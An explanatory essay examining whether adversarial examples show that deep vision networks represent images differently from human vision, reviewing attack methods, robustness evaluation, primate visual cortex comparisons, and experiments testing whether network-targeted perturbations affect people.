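# Do adversarial examples show that deep vision networks represent images in a way fundamentally unlike human vision?

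## What are adversarial examples, and what do they seem to show about vision?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph that the network labels correctly. An attacker adds a faint pattern, and the network then gives the altered picture an unrelated label, often with high confidence. A person can hardly tell the two pictures apart side by side. The name dates from 2013. More than a decade of work on defences has followed, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes networks as still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

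The effect worries engineers because attackers can exploit it, but it also bears on whether deep networks see the way people do. These networks now match people on many tests of object recognition, and their internal activity predicts activity in the visual areas of a monkey's brain well enough that many vision scientists use them as models of it. If a change that doesn't affect a person's judgment can make a network classify a dog as a truck, perhaps the network was never doing what people do. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, count this susceptibility among the "glaring discrepancies" between humans and networks.

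### Images, networks and gradients

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for networks trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in all. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels. Researchers rescale these levels to run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. A change to the picture is a second list of 150,528 numbers, added to the first.

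A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. A deep network computes this function in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The pattern of activity that an image x produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the image, often written φ(x). The last stage is the readout, which in most classifiers computes one weighted sum of the final representation for each possible label, converts these scores into probabilities, and returns the most probable label. A wrong answer can therefore arise because the representation has moved a long way, or because it has moved a little but crossed a badly placed boundary in the readout.

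Training aims to reduce the loss, a quantity that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A program works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The same calculation, carried one step further back to the input, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every value in the image. These slopes make up the gradient an attacker needs, because the sign of each one shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the network's answer worse. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the simplest attack, which uses the gradient to determine whether to increase or decrease each pixel, then shifts all of them at once.

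The attacker's problem has a short formal statement. Let f be the classifier and c the correct label of the image x. Find a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under some stated norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. In a targeted attack the attacker also picks the wrong answer in advance, so that f(x + δ) must equal a chosen label t.

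### The first discoveries

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it. The exact minimum cannot feasibly be found for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which produced adversarial examples for every sample in every network they studied. On AlexNet, which had made deep learning famous in computer vision a year earlier, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps. Their illustrations include a set of altered photographs that AlexNet labelled as ostriches.

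Random noise does much less damage than adversarial distortion. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, adversarial distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left about half of the network's answers correct. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, and random sampling around an image will almost never find a harmful direction.

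Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half produced an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half. When the researchers enlarged the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks shared some weak points despite having no training images in common, which is hard to explain if each weak point is an accident of one training run.

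A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. The method worked on an ImageNet network with a step no larger than the smallest one an 8-bit image file can record. It produced a picture of a panda that the network labelled a gibbon. This picture became the field's standard illustration, and surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint it. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Because the new examples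 took little computation to make, they used them for adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacks made against it as it learns.

With ε = 0.25, one network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. But a change of a quarter of the full brightness range is easy to see. They justified using it because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and because people read the altered digits without difficulty. The altered digits count as adversarial examples because the right answer stays the same for a person, which is a weaker condition than the change being invisible.

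Most later attacks take many small gradient steps, moving the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

### How small is small?

Most studies measure perturbations with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Studies of networks, people and monkeys use different norms, limits on perturbation size and image sizes, so comparing their numbers is of little use without converting them first.

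If each of an image's n values changes by the same amount a, the ℓ2 change is a√n. For n = 150,528, that is about 388a.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour image, every value changed by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 colour image, one pixel turned from black to white | 255/255 | 1.73 |
| 224 × 224 colour image, every value changed by 2/255 | 2/255 | 3.0 |
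| 224 × 224 colour image, every value changed by 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 224 × 224 colour image, every value changed by 6.6/255 | 6.6/255 | 10 |
| 224 × 224 colour image, every value changed by 32/255 | 32/255 | 48.7 |

These ℓ2 sizes are the maxima for a given ℓ∞ budget, though gradient-sign attacks come close to them because they change every value by as much as the budget allows. An ℓ2 budget limits only the overall size of the change, so the attacker can distribute it anywhere in the image. A budget of 3 allows a shift of two brightness levels in every value of a large photograph, or a change from black to white in three pixels.

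According to *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), people barely notice an ℓ2 change of 1 in images of this kind. The robust networks in that study had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Changing every value by 32/255, measured in ℓ∞, produces an ℓ2 change about sixteen times that budget, so a person who errs at 32/255 and a network that errs at an ℓ2 size of 3 have not shown the same weakness. Neither norm measures visibility. Brightening a photograph uniformly by 4/255 produces a change of exactly the same size, on both measures, as a gradient-sign attack that alters every value by 4/255.

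### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target network, including its gradients. An attacker without that knowledge can compute a perturbation on another network and try it on the target. If a perturbation works on a system other than the one it was made for, it is said to transfer. White-box attacks are much stronger than attacks that rely on transfer. In the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, for example, distortions that caused a 100% error rate in the network they were made for caused a 5.9% error rate in its counterpart.

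This matters for comparisons with biology because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. To attack a person or a monkey, experimenters have to build the perturbation on a model and rely on transfer. Guo and colleagues attacked single recording sites in a monkey's visual cortex through a fitted network, so they call the sensitivity they measured a lower bound on what a true white-box attack would reveal. Similarly, an experiment showing that people resist a perturbation made for a network doesn't rule out that a perturbation made for people exists.

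Networks are usually scored by robust accuracy, which in principle is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Nobody can search every possible perturbation, so in practice it is the share still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. A standard network, trained only to classify ordinary images, typically scores close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues examined one that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, but has a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

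Researchers have repeatedly overestimated how robust their networks are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers and, in all cases but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 networks the drop exceeded 10%. One cause they identified is rounding. When a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A gradient attack then has nothing to follow, so the network looks robust. When Croce and Hein divided one such network's final scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, the ordinary attack worked much better.

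Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that take smaller steps when progress stalls, and they differ in the quantity they maximise. The third, FAB, is another white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, only submits altered images and observes the output, so it can still work when the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein offered the suite as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on it that is still the common standard. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, drew on that leaderboard for 186 adversarially trained networks. RobustBench's ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an ℓ2 track with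 a budget of 0.5.

### The primate side of the comparison

Object recognition in people and monkeys depends on the ventral visual pathway, a series of cortical areas running from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to short edges at particular angles. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises evidence that many neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline, and that neurons in IT respond to more complex shapes. Activity in IT distinguishes objects despite changes in their position, size and background.

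That makes IT the natural counterpart of a network's last representation, and Guo and colleagues loosely compare it to the layer just before the readout. The analogy has some experimental support. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained linear classifiers, a simple kind of readout, on recordings from monkeys' IT. The classifiers could tell which of eight objects was in the picture, even when the monkeys had never learned the task.

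Researchers dispute how far the resemblance goes. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, described rapid recognition as a largely feedforward process, with signals passing from one area to the next much as they pass through the layers of a network. But the pathway also has many recurrent connections, which carry signals backwards and sideways, and Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, tested whether recognition depends on them. Some researchers doubt that the areas beyond the earliest ones form a strict hierarchy, and *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* addresses this question.

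Experimenters try to make the comparison fair by limiting what people can do, as in the forced-choice task, where a participant sees an image very briefly and must then pick one label from a short list. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, for example, Kul and Wills (2026) showed participants a fixation point for half a second, then a photograph for 50 or 200 milliseconds, then a mask, a meaningless pattern that cuts short further processing of the image. Participants and networks chose among the same ten categories. People were right 86% of the time at 50 milliseconds and 92% at 200.

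Experimenters show the images briefly for two reasons. In natural viewing, the eyes jump to a new point every 200 to 250 milliseconds, so a shorter display limits the participant to a single glance. Processing in roughly the first 200 milliseconds is also probably still mostly feedforward, like that of the networks. Klein and colleagues showed images for as little as 8.3 milliseconds and allowed only 800 milliseconds for the answer. However, such experiments test vision under time pressure, and someone who picks the wrong label after a 50-millisecond glimpse might well correct it with another second to look.

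### Three meanings of "fundamental"

Researchers have suspected that networks represent images in an alien way since the first attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues called the networks' high accuracy on ordinary photographs a "Potemkin village". They noted that researchers had been using distances between network representations to estimate how different two images look to a person. They judged the resemblance between the two measures "clearly flawed" if images that look identical can belong to completely different classes in the network's representation.

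Whether such a divergence is fundamental depends on what the word means, and there are three candidates.

The divergence could be inherent to deep networks. On this view, for almost every image there is a very similar one that a deep network will see differently from humans, whatever its training data or objective. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they wrote that one might conclude "the model families we use are intrinsically flawed", because the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to mislead.

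It could mean that the divergence results from how people usually train deep networks. Standard training rewards a network for labelling ordinary images correctly, but doesn't constrain how it labels slightly altered versions of them. The same 2014 paper mostly favours this view, and its introduction refers to "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". It cites a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as desired, including functions that resist small perturbations. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and training may never find it. Klein and colleagues, reviewing differences between human and network representations in general, report that these differences seem to depend more on the training objective and data than on the architecture or its scale. That favours the training view, though it is not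 direct evidence about adversarial examples.

The divergence could instead be incidental, in which case the errors are real but a poor guide to how a network represents images. This would be true if a search with complete knowledge of any visual system, including the brain, turned up comparable errors. It would also be true if the network's representation were much like ours and the errors came from the readout.

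Evidence can only partly decide between these views. If a form of training removed the vulnerability, that would refute the claim that the vulnerability is inherent to deep networks, but it would not show that the networks already in use, trained in the ordinary way, represent images as people do.

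## When do different errors show different representations?

The argument from adversarial examples to an alien kind of vision often takes a single sentence. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), wrote that the confidence with which networks misclassify such images suggests that networks and people classify in "fundamentally different ways". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

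1. Certain small perturbations change a network's answer.
2. Small perturbations don't change a person's answer.
3. Experimenters tested the network and the person alike.
4. If two systems tested alike give different answers, they represent the image differently.

Nobody disputes that small perturbations change the answers of standard networks, but much of the debate concerns fooling images instead. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its discussion of adversarial attacks with these images, which look like nothing in particular to a person but which a network labels with over 99% confidence. None of the network's available labels is correct for a fooling image, whereas a perturbed photograph of a panda still has a correct label, which the network gave before the perturbation. An argument that excuses a network's errors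 on fooling images may therefore not excuse its errors on perturbed photographs.

### The attack nobody can run on a person

The second premise covers perturbations designed to fool the person viewing the image, as well as those designed to fool a network. The usual evidence for it is that people still see a panda in the perturbed photograph, but the attacker designed that perturbation to fool a network.

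Networks, too, often resist perturbations made for another system. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one digit-recognition network seldom fooled its counterpart trained on different images. If such resistance showed a fundamentally different way of representing images, those two networks would also differ fundamentally from each other.

An attacker can get a network's gradient from one backward pass. With a person, the nearest equivalent would be to change one value of the image at a time and watch for a change in the response. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would need 150,529 presentations, including one of the original. At two seconds each, they would take about 84 hours without a break and yield one gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Even then the method wouldn't work, because a person gives a label rather than probabilities to many decimal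 places, and the label wouldn't change when a single value shifts slightly.

In 2015 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte pointed out that nobody knows whether this attack would work on a brain, because nobody can run it on one. Each brain may have its own hidden weaknesses, so that an image made to fool one person wouldn't fool the next. He suspected this because any system that learns from a limited set of examples is bound to generalise imperfectly to some of the vast number of images it has never seen. Vision only has to work under natural conditions, where no attacker knows every connection in the brain and can hold an image perfectly still on the retina.

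This is a conjecture. A learner must make errors somewhere, but that doesn't imply that errors lie within a few brightness levels of almost every photograph, which is what researchers found in standard networks. Bowers and colleagues reject Kriegeskorte's related suggestion that adversarial examples are the networks' version of visual illusions. They reply that these "illusions" are nothing like human ones, and that people need no special training to resist them. But no one has ever attacked a person with a perturbation computed from that person's own brain, so the second point assumes a resistance that hasn't been tested.

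### Performance and competence

Unequal access is one of several ways a comparison can be unfair. To deal with them, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

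People and networks receive different input from the same image. A network receives the numbers in the file, while a person receives light from a screen through an eye that sees sharply only at the centre of its view. Some perturbations are smaller than one step of an 8-bit display, so the screen shows the original picture and the person has no change to respond to. Firestone argues that if the eye can't see a perturbation, that may be a reason not to infer any great difference in how the mind and the network process information.

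That is right about the screen, but screen limits don't explain people's resistance to attacks at 4/255 or 8/255, which a display can reproduce. It is only partly right about the eye, because if the retina blurs away a pattern that a network's first layer keeps, the two systems do represent the image differently. That difference is shallow, though, and a blur filter in front of the network might remove it. Firestone accepts that such limits needn't explain all of people's resistance.

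Networks and people also differ in the answers they can give. A network has to pick a label from a fixed list, so it can't reply that something looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Firestone suggests that some of its odd choices are just the best labels available. People who choose from similar lists do pick the network's label more often than chance, although Dujmović and colleagues found the agreement weak. This explanation fits fooling images much better than adversarial examples proper, because a network that calls a panda a gibbon had "panda" on its list.

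Firestone discusses an experiment on image patches that bears more closely on adversarial examples. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small cropped patch until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when they abruptly fail. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks do not. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy fell just as sharply. Adversarial examples have the opposite bias to Ullman's experiment, because experimenters choose the perturbation by testing the network and then show the result to both the network and people. Funke and colleagues could correct the patch experiment by reversing the selection, but nobody can do this for white-box perturbations.

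In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a bias behind many such comparisons that he calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other systems against an inflated picture of human competence. Buckner complains that researchers scrutinise the machine's score but give very little thought to how they chose and scored its human counterpart.

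Firestone doesn't think that every difference between people and networks disappears under fair testing. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, to judge whether two shapes were the same. All of them stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight can't explain this gap, because people did better. People and networks also had the same two answers to choose from, and nobody had tailored the images to people. Adversarial examples can't show that a difference remains under fair testing while researchers can mount a full attack on networks but not on people.

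### Signal, noise or artefact

If some difference does survive, the network is responding to something in the image that people ignore, and it matters what that is. Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that researchers had considered only two possibilities, real patterns in the data and random noise. Buckner added a third, processing artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener wrongly concludes that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

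Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up sine waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots the new level before it settles. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never eliminates it. The overshoot indicates where the jump is but misrepresents how high the signal goes. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help a doctor time the beat, but it could lead to serious mistakes if the doctor used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage.

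The patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit might be like this, useful for predicting labels and yet a product of the network's own processing. If so, the network's representation would still contain something that a person's lacks, but the difference might not be fundamental. Engineers traced the checkerboard patterns in early machine-generated pictures to one setting of the generating network, and could then reduce or remove them. An artefact of vision networks might disappear just as easily with a change of design. A real pattern that people can't see would be harder to get rid of, because it is there for any system able to detect it. For example, some animals have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss.

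To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner recommends triangulation, in which researchers analyse the same data with many different methods and place more trust in features that recur. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks may not be good evidence of this kind for real patterns, because those networks share most of their operations and could share the same artefacts. Buckner acknowledges that researchers won't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

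### One representation, two readouts

Different answers do not by themselves imply different representations, as a toy example shows. Two systems encode each image identically, as a pair of numbers (s, t), where s might measure an object's outline and t its fine texture. A photograph of a dog gives (1, 0.1). Each system answers "dog" if its readout is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The first system's readout is s, and the second's is s + 5t. If a perturbation lowers t by 0.4, the readouts become 1 and −0.5, so the first system still answers "dog" and the second answers "truck".

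| | Before: (1, 0.1) | After: (1, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Readout s | 1 (dog) | 1 (dog) |
| Readout s + 5t | 1.5 (dog) | −0.5 (truck) |

The two systems' representations match each other both before and after the perturbation, and only the weight on t differs. The system that fails started with the higher score but was closer to its boundary. For a readout that computes a weighted sum w · φ, the distance from the representation to the boundary is |w · φ| / ‖w‖. That distance is 1 for the readout s and 1.5 / √26, or about 0.29, for s + 5t.

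Both systems could instead use the readout s + 5t but encode the image differently. If one damps fine texture as it encodes the image, so that the same perturbation lowers its t by only 0.04, its score falls from 1.5 to 1.3 and it still answers "dog", while the other system switches to "truck" as before. An observer who sees only the answers can't distinguish this case from the one in the table, although here the answers differ because the representations do.

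Some single neurons in monkeys' IT turned out to be sensitive to small perturbations. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) similarly argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. In the table, t changes from positive to negative without affecting the system that reads out s. Conversely, if a readout adds up 100 units and a perturbation lowers each by only 0.02, the total falls by 2.

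Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to the toy example. Malhotra and colleagues first trained a 50-layer network on images that it could classify only by shape. They then froze the first 49 layers and trained the last one on new objects that differed both in shape and in some other feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape to classify the new objects, while the network relied on the other feature. Bowers and colleagues infer that a different training history doesn't explain why networks neglect shape. The result also shows that the frozen layers still carried the other feature, and that training the last layer was enough to make the network depend on it.

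### The wider case against networks

Bowers and colleagues compiled a long list of discrepancies between networks and people, starting with adversarial attacks. When an image combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, but one network called it an elephant with 63.9% confidence and didn't have "cat" among its top three answers. Networks are also better at recognizing silhouettes with rearranged parts than silhouettes with roughened outlines, while the reverse is true of people.

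These findings avoid the problem of unequal access, since putting one animal's skin texture on another animal's shape doesn't require the gradient of a network or a person. They strengthen the case that networks and people differ, but they don't show that the difference is permanent. Firestone points out that Geirhos and colleagues trained networks to classify by shape by using restyled images in which texture no longer indicated the correct answer.

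Bowers and colleagues also criticise the main evidence that networks resemble human vision, which is that they predict human errors and brain activity better than other models do. They note that a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock, even though their internal mechanisms have nothing in common. Firestone makes the converse point that systems with similar competence can behave differently. Together, these arguments imply that similar or different behaviour is weak evidence about representation unless experimenters control what drives that behaviour.

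The article appeared with replies from other researchers, including Schrimpf, DiCarlo, Yamins and others, who objected that Bowers and colleagues had no better model to offer and that stimuli made by hand for psychology experiments cover almost none of the space of possible images. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework that researchers can keep extending. These replies give reasons to keep working with networks, but they don't show that networks see the way people do, because the best available model may still be a poor one.

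Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, conceded that current networks fail to explain many findings about human vision. But they argued that the failure of particular networks can't refute the whole class, because networks can in principle implement any computation. This counts against the view that the divergence from human vision is inherent to deep networks. If this argument holds, though, a particular network's success is equally weak evidence for the class.

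In other replies, researchers attributed the mismatch to training. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, wrote that a network trained only to label pictures of single objects will use any cue that works, even a single pixel, whereas animals need vision to understand scenes and act in them. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with Bowers and colleagues about the mismatch and reported that it was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. If they are right, closing the gap will require different data and learning algorithms, not scale alone.

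### Looking past the answers

Researchers have to measure the representation to show that the difference lies there. At every layer of a network, they can compute how far a perturbation moves the activity, ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, and compare it with the usual distance between two dogs or between a dog and a truck. If the perturbed dog lands among the trucks in the network's last representation, while the same picture leaves activity in IT among the dogs, the readout can't be the whole explanation. Firestone cites a 2015 study by Sabour and colleagues, who looked inside networks in a similar way and concluded that human perception and network representations are "clearly at odds". Firestone accepts this as literally true but adds that it may not explain why the representations differ, since the two systems receive different input.

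Researchers can also freeze a network's representation and fit new readouts to it. In the toy example, a new readout that uses only s removes the weakness, because s alone is enough to recognise the dog. If every readout that did well on ordinary photographs were still easy to fool with a new attack designed for it, the representation would be at fault.

A different approach requires no assumptions about the readout. Suppose two images produce exactly the same activity in some layer, but people see a different object in each. Everything after that layer receives the same input for both images, so no readout could tell them apart, and the network has lost a distinction that people make.

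Weaker kinds of evidence can mislead. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that perturbations made for one system may work on another when the two correspond only in part. Overall similarity scores can also mislead. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how far apart each pair of images lies in each system's activity, then correlate the two sets of distances. Bowers and colleagues report that Dujmović and others trained networks to classify photographs by a small patch of pixels planted in each one. When the patches were suitably placed, these networks matched monkey IT as closely as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

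Representations are harder to measure in the brain than in a network. Lonnqvist and colleagues warn that if the cortex spreads its code across a whole population of neurons, there is little guarantee that recordings from a small sample will capture it.

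## Do perturbations made to fool networks affect people?

For years researchers mostly assumed that a perturbation computed on a network does not affect people, and few checked. Experiments have since detected an effect, and researchers now argue about how large it is and what it implies about vision.

### A 63-millisecond glimpse

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, could not compute gradients for human vision, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They computed each perturbation on ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also placed a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does, to keep the attack from exploiting detail that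 a viewer would not receive. For the main test, they kept only the perturbed images that fooled all ten networks.

The photographs came from ImageNet and covered three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross, then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast masks in quick succession. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbation pushed the networks towards the wrong class of the pair, and could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255 (an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 32). Elsayed and colleagues chose this size, which was visible to people, to make transfer more likely. They judged that a person with unlimited time would still give the original label.

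People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Accuracy fell in 69 of the 91 combinations of a participant and a pair of classes (most participants saw more than one pair). Any visible noise might have this effect, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern has the same size and texture as the original but no longer lines up with the object. On two networks that were not used in the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the classes, and the flipped ones less than 2% of the time. People also did worse with the upright version than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91 combinations.

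*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by largely the same team, reports the same data with a clearer estimate of the effect. The upright perturbations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.66.

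The flipped control leaves open the possibility that an upright perturbation covers the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat, such as the muzzle, while the flipped one misses them. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with trials on which neither answer was right, using a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40. For example, someone sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane, which has no muzzle to cover, perturbed towards "dog". In all three pairs of classes, people chose the targeted label significantly more than half the time. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

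These trials are the best evidence in the study because they show that people's errors went in the direction the attack was designed to push them. The pictures generally didn't fool viewers who could look for as long as they liked, so Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the cortex's recurrent connections, which need time to act, might protect people. They also allowed that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that feedforward networks can't help find.

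Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task online with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on the perturbed pictures and 8.9% on the controls. This 4.6-point gap is within the range found for brief displays, so there is no clear sign that longer viewing removes the effect. The team accepted that some of the effect, in both versions of the task, might come from perturbations hiding informative parts of the picture.

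### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images that other researchers had made purely to fool networks. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, each with 200 or 400 participants, and set no time limit. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the machine's labels.

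Five of the experiments used fooling images, and the other three used altered versions of recognisable things. One showed handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, and people had to choose among the nine other digits. Another used photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, covering about 2% of the picture, which made a network label a daisy as a jaguar. The last used computer-rendered objects, such as an orange whose surface texture made a network label it a power drill. All three attacks leave visible marks, but their sizes can't be compared directly with a limit of 32 levels because they restrict which parts of an image change, or how the surface looks.

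Zhou and Firestone reported high agreement between people and networks. In their first experiment, 98% of people picked the network's label more often than chance, and the figure was at least 81% in every experiment. Dujmović and colleagues objected that this measure treats a person who barely beats chance the same as one who agrees with the network every time. They reanalyzed the data to calculate how often people chose the network's label on average.

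| Images | Answers offered | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 patterns like television static | Match a label to one of the 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
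| 100 perturbed digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two experiments with 48 labels show that the measures can give very different results. A person guessing blindly would match the network on one image out of 48 on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as beating chance, along with half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would pass this test by guessing blindly. About 90% of the real participants passed, but none of the 335 agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

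Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Agreement five times higher than chance is not a coincidence, so people were getting some information from the patterns, but not enough to identify what the network had identified. On average, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth among people's preferences. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images, while a few images looked like their labels, including one labelled "chain-link fence".

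The last three rows matter most for adversarial examples in the strict sense. Agreement on the digits was only about five points above chance. Agreement on the noisy patches was much higher, but the attack's inventors had already noticed that the patches sometimes look like miniature pictures of the target. A person who sees a tiny jaguar in the corner of a photograph of a daisy can guess "jaguar" without mistaking the daisy for a jaguar.

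### Choosing harder alternatives

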